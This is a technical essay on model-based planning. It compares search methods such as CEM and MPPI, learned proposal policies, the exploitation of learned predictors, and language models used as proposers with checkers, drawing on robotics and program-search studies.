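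Frequent replanning corrects prediction errors before they build up, and short plans are easier to search. But the planner doesn't predict anything beyond its horizon, so the evaluator has to recognise progress towards more distant goals. *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) describes how this fails when a robot arm plans towards a photograph of the finished task. Reaching for an object can make the scene look less like the photograph at first, so a planner that predicts only a few steps ahead may never reach for it.

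### Three ways to search for a sequence

The simplest method, *random shooting*, applies best-of-N to whole sequences of actions. It draws N sequences from an uninformed proposal distribution and picks the one whose outcome the evaluator scores highest. The evaluator only has to rank the outcomes correctly, so doubling every score would not change the choice.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) updates its proposals over several rounds. It starts with a normal distribution for every number in the sequence, draws N sequences and keeps the K best, called the elites. It then replaces the mean and spread of each distribution with those of the elites, and draws again. The mean after the last round is the plan. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) explains that CEM treats the predictor as a black box. CEM therefore needs scores, but no information about how a small change in an action would alter the outcome.

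CEM also uses only the ranking of candidates, but it works well only if sequences close to the elites tend to be good too. If an obstacle is in front of the robot, half the elites may pass it on the left and half on the right, and their average runs into it. If every candidate fails equally, the choice of elites is arbitrary and the next round is no better than the last.

*Path-integral planning*, usually in a form called MPPI, keeps all the sampled sequences and averages them. A sequence with predicted cost *S* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*S*/λ), where λ is a temperature that the designer sets. A sequence with cost 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with cost 2 when λ is 1, and about 22,000 times when λ is 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the method turns into random shooting. Because the weights depend on differences in cost, the evaluator has to get the sizes of those differences right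 as well as rank the sequences correctly. Changing the units of cost without adjusting λ will also change what the robot does.

### What happens with more joints and longer plans

CEM handles large search spaces better than random shooting because it can improve a plan gradually, but it struggles with long sequences. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction through the space of sequences, and CEM keeps the best 20 of 4,096. On average, the mean moves 2.9 standard deviations in that direction. It also drifts sideways, because the 20 kept sequences differ at random in every other direction. This drift is about one standard deviation when a sequence consists of 20 numbers, but about 5.5 when it consists of 600, which is nearly twice the useful movement.

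The drift is harmless if the other directions don't affect the outcome, but a walking robot's balance usually depends on many of them. Keeping the best 410 sequences would reduce the drift to 1.2 standard deviations, but it would also reduce the useful movement to 1.8, so the planner would need more rounds.

Engineers can improve the starting distribution without training a policy. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) starts each search from the previous plan, shifted forward in time. This shifted plan is a proposal that the previous search has already fitted to the current goal. The method also makes the random variations persist from one step to the next, so candidates include sustained movements as well as jitter.

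### Starting from a learned policy

A learned policy can provide a better starting point. POPLIN, a planner that Wang and Ba introduced in 2020, does this in two ways. According to the *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), the policy in POPLIN-A predicts an initial action sequence, which CEM then adjusts. In POPLIN-P, CEM adjusts the parameters of the policy network itself, on the theory that the parameters already capture the structure of good action sequences. *A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (2022) extends the idea to several CEM searches, each with its own policy network.

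Sampled MuZero, a version of MuZero for large action spaces, draws a limited number of actions from its policy and searches only among those. TD-MPC2 considers action sequences from a learned policy alongside random ones, and uses a value function to estimate rewards beyond the planning horizon.

*Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of how much a learned proposal distribution matters. The test used two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and a small humanoid, the OP3, with 20. Each robot had three tasks: walking forwards, walking backwards, and moving into a target pose. In the pose task, a new target appeared each time the robot reached the current one. There were thousands of target poses, so this task was in effect a large family of related tasks.

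Byravan and colleagues compared random proposals with proposals from a policy trained to imitate an already successful agent. The policy received data about the robot's own body but not about the target. The table gives average rewards for their sequential Monte Carlo planner, which extends many partial plans at once, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. The planner planned 30 steps ahead, drew 2,000 samples, and used the true reward but no value function.

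| Proposals and planning | Ant forwards | Ant backwards | Ant poses | OP3 forwards | OP3 backwards | OP3 poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no planning | 0 | 0 | 197 | 5 | −14 | 9 |
| Random, planning with perfect simulator | 717 | 715 | 378 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Learned, no planning | 615 | 693 | 56 | 277 | 318 | 36 |
| Learned, planning with perfect simulator | 1,064 | 1,207 | 373 | 112 | 472 | 178 |
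| Learned, planning with learned predictor | 1,177 | 1,095 | 420 | 247 | 473 | 170 |
| Successful agent | 1,580 | 1,580 | 650 | 480 | 570 | 730 |

For the humanoid, planning with a perfect predictor barely helped when the proposals were random. On the pose task, it raised the score from 9 to 11. CEM did no better with random proposals, scoring between 10 and 13 on the three humanoid tasks. On the pose task, the learned proposals scored 36 by themselves and 178 with planning, so the two parts together did far better than either alone, as with AlphaGo.

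The results for the ant are less favourable to learned proposals. Planning with random proposals and a perfect simulator reached nearly half the successful agent's score at walking, and learned proposals brought no clear benefit on the pose task. Planning also lowered the humanoid's score at walking forwards, from 277 when it followed the learned policy directly to 112 when it planned from that policy with a perfect simulator. Byravan and colleagues don't explain this drop, but a planner without a value function may have chosen movements that gained speed within 30 steps and led to a fall afterwards.

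On the walking tasks, the learned proposals probably already contained much of the goal, because a policy that imitates a robot walking forwards will tend to walk forwards even if it has no information about the task. On the pose tasks, the proposals could supply only general habits of movement, and the humanoid's planner reached about a quarter of the successful agent's score.

### Learning the proposals and the planner together

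Byravan and colleagues then trained agents from scratch. Each agent took half its actions from the planner and half directly from the proposal policy, which was trained with MPO, a model-free algorithm. On the pose tasks, these agents learned faster than agents trained with MPO alone, and the humanoid also performed better at the end of training. The advantage was small on the simpler walking tasks, where well-tuned MPO already came close to the best achievable score.

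On the pose tasks, a policy trained with a planner but tested without it performed only about as well as one trained without a planner. When Byravan and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the actions the agent had taken, it performed as well on its own as the agent did with planning. They conclude that a planner can be distilled into a policy without loss of performance. Imitation also improved the agents that had no planner, so not all of the gain came from storing the results of search.

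Giving an agent a trained predictor at the start made surprisingly little difference, even when the predictor came from the same task. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the shortage of good proposals limited the agents, so better predictions could not help much.

They write in the abstract that transferring proposals and predictors from related tasks can significantly improve performance, but the detailed results are more mixed. Reusing proposals sped up learning when the task stayed the same. Transferring them from forward walking to target poses, or from target poses to backward walking, slowed learning and lowered final performance, especially for the humanoid.

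### Robot arms that plan without a policy

More recent work on robot arms provides evidence on the other side. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a predictor that learned from video, including about 62 hours of a robot arm moving, with no labels for the task or whether the arm succeeded. Given a picture of the goal, the planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find an action whose predicted result resembles that picture. CEM starts from a normal distribution centred on zero and uses no learned policy.

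The researchers tested this planner on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot training data. It reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, grasped the cup in 15% of trials and the box in none, and it moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. In these tests, a good predictor with uninformed proposals beat a learned policy without a planner.

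However, the planner looked only one step ahead and drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. For tasks that moved an object to a new place, people also supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. *V-JEPA 2* attributes the difficulty of longer plans to growing prediction errors and an exponentially growing search space. One of its suggestions for faster planning is to train a policy that starts the search.

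*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) removed the intermediate pictures. Its planner looked five steps ahead and drew 4,096 candidates per round. It still used no learned policy, which the paper lists as a limitation. With the largest predictor (8 billion parameters), the arm grasped an object in 67% of trials, kept one lifted in 50%, and moved one to a new place in 27%.

They also varied the size of the predictor while keeping the planner's settings fixed. With the smallest predictor, which has 22 million parameters, success rates on the same tasks were 30%, 2% and 17%. Better prediction therefore improved competence considerably without any change to the initial proposals. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar effect on other robot-arm tasks, where replacing only the predictor raised success from 35.2% to 58.3%.

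Inaccurate predictions caused some apparent failures of search. In one of Zholus and colleagues' simulated tasks, the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance. Larger predictors did not reliably do better until the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. After that, success improved steadily with the amount of training, which showed that the search could find a way around the appliance when the predictions were accurate enough.

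Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of removing the policy. Their planner starts CEM from a sequence proposed by a policy trained on ten demonstrations of each of four tasks. A separate video model, trained on the same demonstrations, turns a written instruction into pictures of intermediate stages. On a real arm, the full system succeeded in 68.8% of 80 trials. Without the policy, it succeeded in 55.0%, and the policy without the planner succeeded in 13.8%. Planning directly towards the final picture, with neither the policy nor the intermediate pictures, never succeeded.

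The policy accounted for 11 extra successes in 80 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. It also raised success when the arm had little time to plan, and in a simulated pushing task, even a policy that succeeded only 3.3% of the time by itself made planning more efficient. The intermediate pictures had a much larger effect, raising success from 0% to 55%. They are also learned suggestions, but about which situations to aim for instead of which actions to take, so the planner without a policy still relied on a kind of proposal.

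### Help from the choice of actions

The search problem is much smaller for all of these arms than for Byravan's humanoid. The table shows how many numbers each planner has to choose at once when it has no learned policy.

| Planner | Numbers per action | Steps ahead | Numbers in a plan | Result without a learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byravan and colleagues, humanoid | 20 | 30 | 600 | Under 3% of a successful agent's score |
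| Byravan and colleagues, ant | 8 | 30 | 240 | 45% to 62% of a successful agent's score |
| Zholus and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 20 | 27% to 67% of trials succeed |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | 2 | 8 | 55% succeed with intermediate pictures, 0% without |
| *V-JEPA 2* | 7 | 1 | 7 | 25% to 100% of trials succeed |

The humanoid and ant results come from perfect simulators. The tasks differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of size. For example, an arm can often try again after a poor move, while the humanoid's attempt ends when it falls. Still, none of the planners that succeeded with a real arm and no learned policy had to choose more than 20 numbers at once.

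Designers made the planner's problem small. The arm that Zholus and colleagues used has seven joints and a gripper, but the planner chooses only how far to move the hand in three directions and what to do with the gripper. The hand's orientation stays fixed, and conventional control software works out how to move the joints. The robot also finishes each movement before the planner chooses the next, so a single action can move the hand several centimetres.

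If each number had to fall within a particular tenth of its range, choosing eight of them would take 26.6 bits and choosing four would take 13.3. Over five steps, the simpler action space would save about 66 bits. This saving is a rough count, since different joint positions can put the hand in the same place, but it is twice the total for the ten-step example.

The rules of Go give AlphaGo similar help. Each of its actions is a whole move, and a few moves can decide a game. A planner that had to choose the muscle movements for picking up a stone would need a very long sequence to achieve anything. Having whole moves as actions makes the search easier, but it doesn't fully explain AlphaGo's competence. Every Go program has the same actions, and AlphaGo played much worse with cruder proposals, so it still needed good ones.

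Data can also narrow the search without a policy that reacts to each situation. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) plans with compact codes for movements instead of joint commands. CEM starts from a normal distribution fitted to the codes in the training data, so its first candidates resemble movements in that data. This starting distribution doesn't depend on the current scene or goal.

This kind of help is less tied to one goal than a policy trained for a single task. Zholus and colleagues used the same actions and planner settings for all three of their real-robot tasks and changed only the goal picture. But a designer's choice of actions can still rule out some goals. If the planner can't turn the robot's hand, the robot can't pour from a cup, even if the planner could perfectly predict the result.

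## Can a learned predictor be trusted on actions its own policy would not take?

A system that learns to predict outcomes needs examples of actions and their results, and these examples often come from a policy that already serves some goal. Suppose the policy spends a fraction *d*(*s*) of its time in state *s* and takes action *a* there with probability π(*a* | *s*). Training a predictor on this experience minimises its average error,

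Σ *d*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *e*(*s*, *a*),

where *e*(*s*, *a*) is the error for that action in that state. If the policy takes an action once in 10,000 visits, even a large error about it barely affects the average. The predictor may still be right about a rare action if its effects resemble those of common ones, but training does little to correct it when it is wrong.

A planner that takes the action with the highest predicted score tends to pick actions that the predictor is wrong about. Suppose ten familiar actions and a hundred unfamiliar ones are all worth 0, and the prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar actions and 1 for unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest predicted score will be about 0.15 among the familiar actions and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar action, even if one of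 the familiar actions is really worth 1. An imperfect evaluator causes a similar problem, but this one can occur even with a perfect evaluator, because the predictor gives it an outcome to score that won't happen.

A planner can exploit errors in a learned predictor, which researchers call *model exploitation*. In one simulated task, a robot has to get a ball into a cup. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that a common failure was a plan to move the ball through the solid bottom of the cup. Combining several predictors was not enough to prevent exploitation.

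How far a predictor can be trusted also depends on the search method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners that used the same predictor in a simulated maze. One used the cross-entropy method, and the other was gradient-based, repeatedly adjusting its actions in the direction that most improved the predicted result. The gradient-based planner found plans that had good predicted results but failed in the simulator. With the cross-entropy method, there was practically no gap between predicted and simulated results.

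### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a planner can adjust its policy slightly in any direction, its predictor must rank all policies exactly by their real results, rank them all as equal, or rank at least one worse policy above a better one. So a predictor that distinguishes between some policies can't err only by ranking others as equal, which would be harmless because it would never favour the worse policy. The proof compares the small policy changes that improve predicted results with those that improve real results. If the directions that improve predicted and real results ever differ, some small change improves one and worsens the other. If they never differ, the two rankings are the same.

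The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the reversed pair may differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a serious reversal becomes possible. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the predictor's largest error about any action in any state, on a scale from 0, when the predicted and true probabilities of the next state match, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. The predictor can't reverse two policies that differ by more than ε in both predicted and real reward, provided that the planner's effective horizon is at most

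*H* = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 makes the allowed horizon only about nine times as long. Because δ is the largest error for any action, a predictor that is almost perfect on its own policy's actions but completely wrong about one other action has δ = 1, which lowers the limit to two steps. If the planner never proposes that action, its error does not affect the limit.

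Planning over short horizons and replanning often can work well. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in the Acrobot task, and credits this partly to its short horizon. But distant targets remain difficult for such a planner. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) gave a planner for simulated robot arms a perfect simulator and let it look five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned predictor, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so prediction errors were not the main problem there.

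### MuZero's predictor away from its own policy

The breadth-first test with a perfect simulator suggested that MuZero's value function is unreliable for actions its policy rarely takes. He, Moerland and colleagues tested the learned predictor in a similar way in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

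The study tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two tasks, from states the agents reached. It compared the total reward the predictor gave for each sequence with the total the sequence actually produced. The error was larger for sequences that were less likely under the agent's own policy. This held in all three tasks and throughout training, and it seemed to become clearer as training went on, perhaps because the policies became less varied. Even for the agents' own behaviour, predictions were very accurate only over short horizons.

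He et al. also used the predictor from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early predictors made large errors about the better policies that the agents learned later. This limits planning, because even a deeper search won't find a better policy that the predictor scores low. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where they tested only five steps ahead.

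They then ran MuZero's usual tree search with a uniform policy in place of the learned one. To measure what the predictor contributed, they also replaced the value function with random playouts inside the predictor.

| Task | Search with a uniform policy | Search with the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Partly works | Better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone |
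| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy alone |

When the same search used a perfect simulator, a uniform policy was also a handicap, but the handicap shrank quickly as the number of simulations grew. With the learned predictor, the handicap was larger in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and extra simulations did not quickly remove it. If good proposals only saved time, more simulations should have made up for their absence with either the simulator or the predictor. He and colleagues conclude that the policy also keeps the search among actions that the predictor gets right. They checked this directly in Cart Pole and found that predictions along the search's paths were more accurate when the learned policy guided it.

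This may explain why a perfect simulator improved MuZero so little in the earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues. Their search still used the learned policy, so it may rarely have reached situations where the learned predictor fails.

MuZero's predictor is unusual, however, because it is trained to predict only the rewards, values and policy choices that follow, not what the next screen will look like. He et al. warn against applying their results directly to other systems, and they suggest that a predictor trained on richer information might generalise better. Their planning test was also hard, because random playouts contain many actions that the policy would not take, even when the policy guides the rest of the search. With its normal value function, MuZero did substantially better with planning than without it in all three tasks.

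### Keeping plans close to the data

The problem is more serious when a planner has only a fixed dataset and can't try an action to check the prediction. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that leads to unfamiliar states or actions. In the example with 110 actions, a planner that applied a penalty of 3 to the unfamiliar ones would nearly always choose a familiar action worth 1. But it would also reject an unfamiliar action worth 3.5 more often than not.

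Methods differ in how they detect unfamiliar plans and how severely they treat them. MOReL (2020) replaces any highly uncertain outcome with a state that the agent can never leave. *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (2019) trains a second model on the same data as the predictor and uses it to penalise unusual plans. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports that it reduced the effects of prediction errors in simulated robot tasks.

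A planner can also stay near the data by proposing actions that imitate it, which has the same effect as a penalty. Alrasheed and colleagues let a learned predictor choose among eight actions proposed by a robot policy, and success across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that takes over from a robot policy when the policy stops making progress. The planner starts the cross-entropy method from the policy's action and varies that action only in ways common in recorded movements.

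In 3,000 simulated trials, this raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%. With the planner, 369 trials succeeded that would have failed without it, and 102 failed that would have succeeded. On four of the tasks, replacing the variations based on recorded movements with generic smooth noise lowered success from 80.9% to 76.2%. Crosby and colleagues say that their proposals reduce exploitation without eliminating it. In one task, the predictor showed the robot grasping a thin wine bottle when it had not, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over.

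Staying close to the data also limits which plans a planner can find. If the data come from a mediocre policy and the best plan looks nothing like them, a cautious planner will reject that plan even when the predictor predicts its outcome correctly.

### Is a predictor neutral between goals?

In the oracle construction, the same predictor serves any goal equally well. A "goal-neutral" predictor could be one that contains no objective, or one that is equally reliable whatever the objective, and a predictor can have the first property without the second. For example, a predictor trained on ten thousand home-cooked dinners might contain no preference for edible food. It would be accurate about rice boiled for twenty minutes, but perhaps not about rice boiled for three hours, because few cooks have a reason to boil it that long. Its predictions would therefore be worse for someone making wallpaper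 paste than for someone making dinner.

MuZero's predictor learns about the rewards of a single task and need not model anything else. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) write in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that neural predictors in reinforcement learning are generally tied to their training task. Their alternative calculates rewards from a set of explicit symbols, so it can switch to any new objective that those symbols can express.

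Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a predictor on recorded movements with no rewards. They could then give the planner a new task by changing only the formula that scored the predicted outcomes. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, the planner generalised better than five methods that learned without a predictor, which is good evidence that one predictor can be used for many goals.

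The same study also shows that a gap in the data can make some goals much harder to reach. In a simulated pair of rooms joined by a door, the planner had to reach a point in the other room. It succeeded 79.6% of the time when the predictor had learned from good data, but only 34.4% when the predictor had learned from a dataset of the same size in which no recorded path went through the door. Another method, which learned distances between states, succeeded every time with either dataset. The data without door crossings therefore contained enough information for the task, and part of the failure must come from how the predictor and planner used it.

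### Learning from broader experience

If narrow data cause the problem, developers can collect broader data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tests this by comparing two robot predictors. Both learned from the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each also learned from its own set of 1,000 further attempts, with one set produced by a more varied policy than the other. On new episodes, the predictor with the more varied data was more accurate at every horizon in both tasks.

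An ordinary accuracy test may not show the benefit of broader training. In *pico-WAM* (2026), a predictor trained only on demonstrations was about as accurate as one with broader training at predicting the results of expert actions. On random actions, the broader training cut the error roughly threefold. Even with the better predictor, though, the planner chose plans with a predicted progress of 10.9 pixels that achieved only 1.2.

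More data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *PlayPolicy* (2026) describes a robot that gathered its own data by playing with objects. Increasing the data from about half an hour to five hours reduced the average error in predicting rotation 50 steps ahead from 35.0° to 28.4°, with most of the gain in the first two hours. Agrawal and colleagues added the data that a planner most needs. They ran the planner's plans in a simulator and retrained the predictor on the true results, but the gap between predicted and real outcomes did not close. Training the predictor on small changes chosen to cause the largest errors worked better, raising the success rate in the maze from 68% to 98%.

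Exploratory data can still support planning without any expert examples. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) reports that a system trained only on random movement learned to reach distant points in mazes, and that it did better when the movement had covered more of the maze. The data don't have to include complete solutions, because a predictor can learn what each step does and a planner can then combine the steps. But if a door opens only after a specific sequence of ten steps, random exploration will almost never produce data about the room behind it. Random walks also tend to return to states they have already visited. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found this in standard planning problems and had to modify its walks to reach more distant states.

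Collecting broad data is therefore a search problem too, and researchers often use learned suggestions to solve it. The robot in *PlayWorld* (2026) tries varied behaviour but stays close to what an existing policy would do, because exploring wherever the predictor is most uncertain can be unstable on a real robot. *SENSEI* (2025) explores without a task reward, using a vision-language model's judgements of what is interesting to decide where to look. A predictor trained this way may serve many goals, but it will have more data about what the vision-language model rated as interesting.

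## What does a language model contribute when it proposes and a checker selects?

Given the beginning of a document, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the document and repeats.

The same model can serve as an outcome predictor or as a proposal distribution, depending on the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The cook left the rice on high heat for ten minutes after the water had boiled away, and when she lifted the lid". This gives the situation and the action, so a likely continuation describes the outcome, *f*(*s*, *a*). Now suppose the prompt is "It was half past seven, six guests were due at eight, and there was nothing in the house but rice, eggs and onions. The cook decided to". This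 gives only the situation, so a likely continuation describes an action, and the model is serving as *q*(*a* | *s*), the probability of an action given the situation.

Training doesn't separate these two kinds of prediction. Much of what people write records what someone with a goal did next, as in repair manuals, chess games, proofs and the histories of software projects. To predict such text well, a model has to give high probability to the kinds of things competent people do. AlphaGo's original policy network did this in a narrow domain, by learning to predict the moves of strong amateurs.

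A language model partly fills the gap in Armstrong's oracle construction, because it can also predict what a good chemist would try next, and those predictions can serve as candidates. But the candidates will mostly be things chemists already try, including their usual mistakes, and they may reflect some preferences of the people who wrote the training text.

### One model in two roles

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, used a language model both to predict where objects are and to propose actions. Their planner carries out requests such as "I want to have some fruit please" in a simulated home, where it can't see everything at once. To predict where the fridge is, for example, it repeatedly asks the model to complete the line "Possible positions of fridge:" and treats the answers as samples of where the fridge might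 be. To propose actions, it prompts the model with the request, the current observation and the actions so far, followed by "Next plan:". If many of the answers begin with opening the fridge, that action gets a high probability. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these probabilities in nearly the same formula as AlphaGo.

The combination did better than either following the model's suggestions without search or searching with the model's predictions alone. Zhao and colleagues explain that the predictions make the policy more accurate and the policy makes the search more efficient.

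Zhao and colleagues use the principle of minimum description length to decide whether a language model should serve as a policy or a world model for a given task. On this principle, the method with the shorter description should make fewer errors on new cases. For example, a policy that directly gives the product of two four-digit numbers amounts to a table of about 81 million products. If the model supplies only the hundred products of single digits, an ordinary program can do the long multiplication. Similarly, a policy for planning flights among 100 cities needs the next stop for 9,900 pairs of current city and destination. If each city has direct flights to five others, a world model needs only those 500 flights, and a search can combine them into routes. Zhao and colleagues found that the world model worked better for flights.

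By the same principle, a policy is better when good behaviour is easier to describe than its consequences. "Turn off the gas before leaving" is a short rule, but predicting what could happen in a kitchen with the gas left on would take a detailed model. The comparison also depends on treating the policy as a table of answers. A language model that writes out a long multiplication step by step needs only the single-digit products too, so its policy can have a short description without a separate search.

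*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes using one model in both roles as common. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) used a single model to suggest actions and predict the next state. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this system based its scores partly on the model's evaluation and the probability it assigned to each action. On a block-stacking puzzle, a 33-billion-parameter model using this search outperformed GPT-4 reasoning without search.

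When one model supplies the candidates, the predictions and the scores, its mistakes can reinforce each other. If it wrongly assigns a high probability to apples being in the fridge, it may propose opening the fridge, predict that the apples are inside and give the plan a high score. Rewarding likely actions also favours what people usually do, even when the goal requires something unusual.

Search is more useful when it tests a language model's proposals against something other than the model's own predictions. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) used a language model in a simulated household to guide local search, which improves a plan through small changes. The search helped most when the household differed from what the model's plans assumed, and giving the model more information about the household did not have the same effect.

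A model can also narrow the search before predicting any outcomes. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), the model first lists the actions that seem feasible, then predicts outcomes only for those. In tests with three blocks on a table, this made the search more efficient but introduced a bias, because the search depends on the model's judgement of which actions are feasible.

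### Sampling the same model many times

When a checker can reliably recognise success, we can measure how often a model's proposals include a right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured the share of problems with at least one right answer. The models are now old, but the experiment shows clearly how that share changes with the number of samples.

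| Model | Task | Solved with one sample | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing software issues | 15.9% | 56% with 250 samples |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 samples |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 samples |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | Programming contests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 samples |

The Pythia models never solved a contest problem, so a checker had no correct solution to select. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. On the mathematics problems, any answer with the right final result counted as correct, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

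The share of problems solved at least once, *c*, often grew smoothly with the number of samples, *k*. Brown and colleagues found that *c* ≈ exp(*ak*ᵇ) fitted many of the curves, with *a* and *b* depending on the model and the task. For a single problem that each sample solves with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which rises from 5% to 95% as *k* grows about sixtyfold. A more gradual rise, over several orders of magnitude, therefore means that the problems differ greatly in how often the model solves them.

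If every contest problem had been equally hard for Gemma-2B, a success rate of 0.02% per sample would have let it solve 86% of them within 10,000 samples. It solved 7.1%, so its successes must be concentrated on a small share of the problems. On most of the others, fewer than one in 10,000 samples is a correct program. Selecting from 10,000 samples can supply about 13 bits of information, which is less than these problems require.

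For models of the same family on the same task, the curves had similar shapes but were shifted along the logarithmic axis showing the number of samples. To solve any given share of the problems, a better model therefore needs roughly the same fraction of the samples that a weaker model needs. If that fraction is a tenth, the advantage of its proposals is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

Sampling a weaker model several times can cost less than sampling a better model once. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the software issues for $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. When Brown and colleagues compared two Llama models using the same amount of computation, the smaller one did better on the mathematics problems, but the larger one nearly always did better on the programming contests.

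These gains largely disappear without a reliable checker. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 126 of 128 mathematics problems (98.4%) at least once, up from 82.9% with 100 samples. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answers by majority vote and with a learned reward model. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%, or 53 problems. It did not choose the right answer for the other 73 problems that the model had solved at least once.

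Majority voting levels off because it uses no information beyond the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A hundred samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but that wrong answer will nearly always outvote it, and more samples make this more certain.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

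Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a successor to its FunSearch, also shows the model the results of earlier attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes this kind of search using the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles can differ in size but can't overlap, and the aim is to maximize the sum of their radii.

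A person first writes a scoring program, which checks a list of circle centres and radii and adds up the radii if the arrangement is valid. The system also needs a starting program that outputs such a list. It then puts one or more earlier programs into the language model's prompt, choosing them for a mixture of high scores and variety, and the model writes a new version. The system runs this version, scores its output and stores the program with its score for use in later prompts. The system repeats these steps until the budget runs out, and the highest-scoring program is the result.

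Each arrangement consists of 78 numbers, so drawing them at random would be hopeless. But the language model doesn't have to guess them all either. It can write a program that tries many arrangements and returns the best one, or calls a standard optimisation package to adjust the radii. The model then proposes a search procedure, and an ordinary algorithm does much of the searching.

### How much does the search procedure add?

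Gideoni and colleagues compared systems of this kind with two much simpler methods. *Independent sampling* is best-of-N with programs written by a language model. *Sequential sampling* also shows the model some of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully. It favours high-scoring programs only when it picks the final winner. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they used a similar open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, for the mathematical problems and optimisation contests. For machine-learning competitions, they used AIDE.

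| Task | Budget per problem | Existing system | Independent sampling did at least as well | Sequential sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 |
| Optimisation contests | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run for each mathematical problem, so individual results may be due to chance. But overall, the elaborate procedures brought little benefit. Seeing earlier programs did seem to help in the machine-learning competitions, where independent sampling usually lost to AIDE.

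Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems, probably with a smaller budget and less expert guidance. It did much worse on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both simple methods reached 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often list the spheres' positions directly instead of building on known arrangements. AlphaEvolve's larger resources may also explain some of the gap.

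The people who set up a search can make more difference than the search procedure. ShinkaEvolve found the best published circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three runs without them. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, all the methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 with the same budget. Some of the finished system's competence therefore comes from its designers, just as a robot planner benefits when someone gives it a convenient set of actions.

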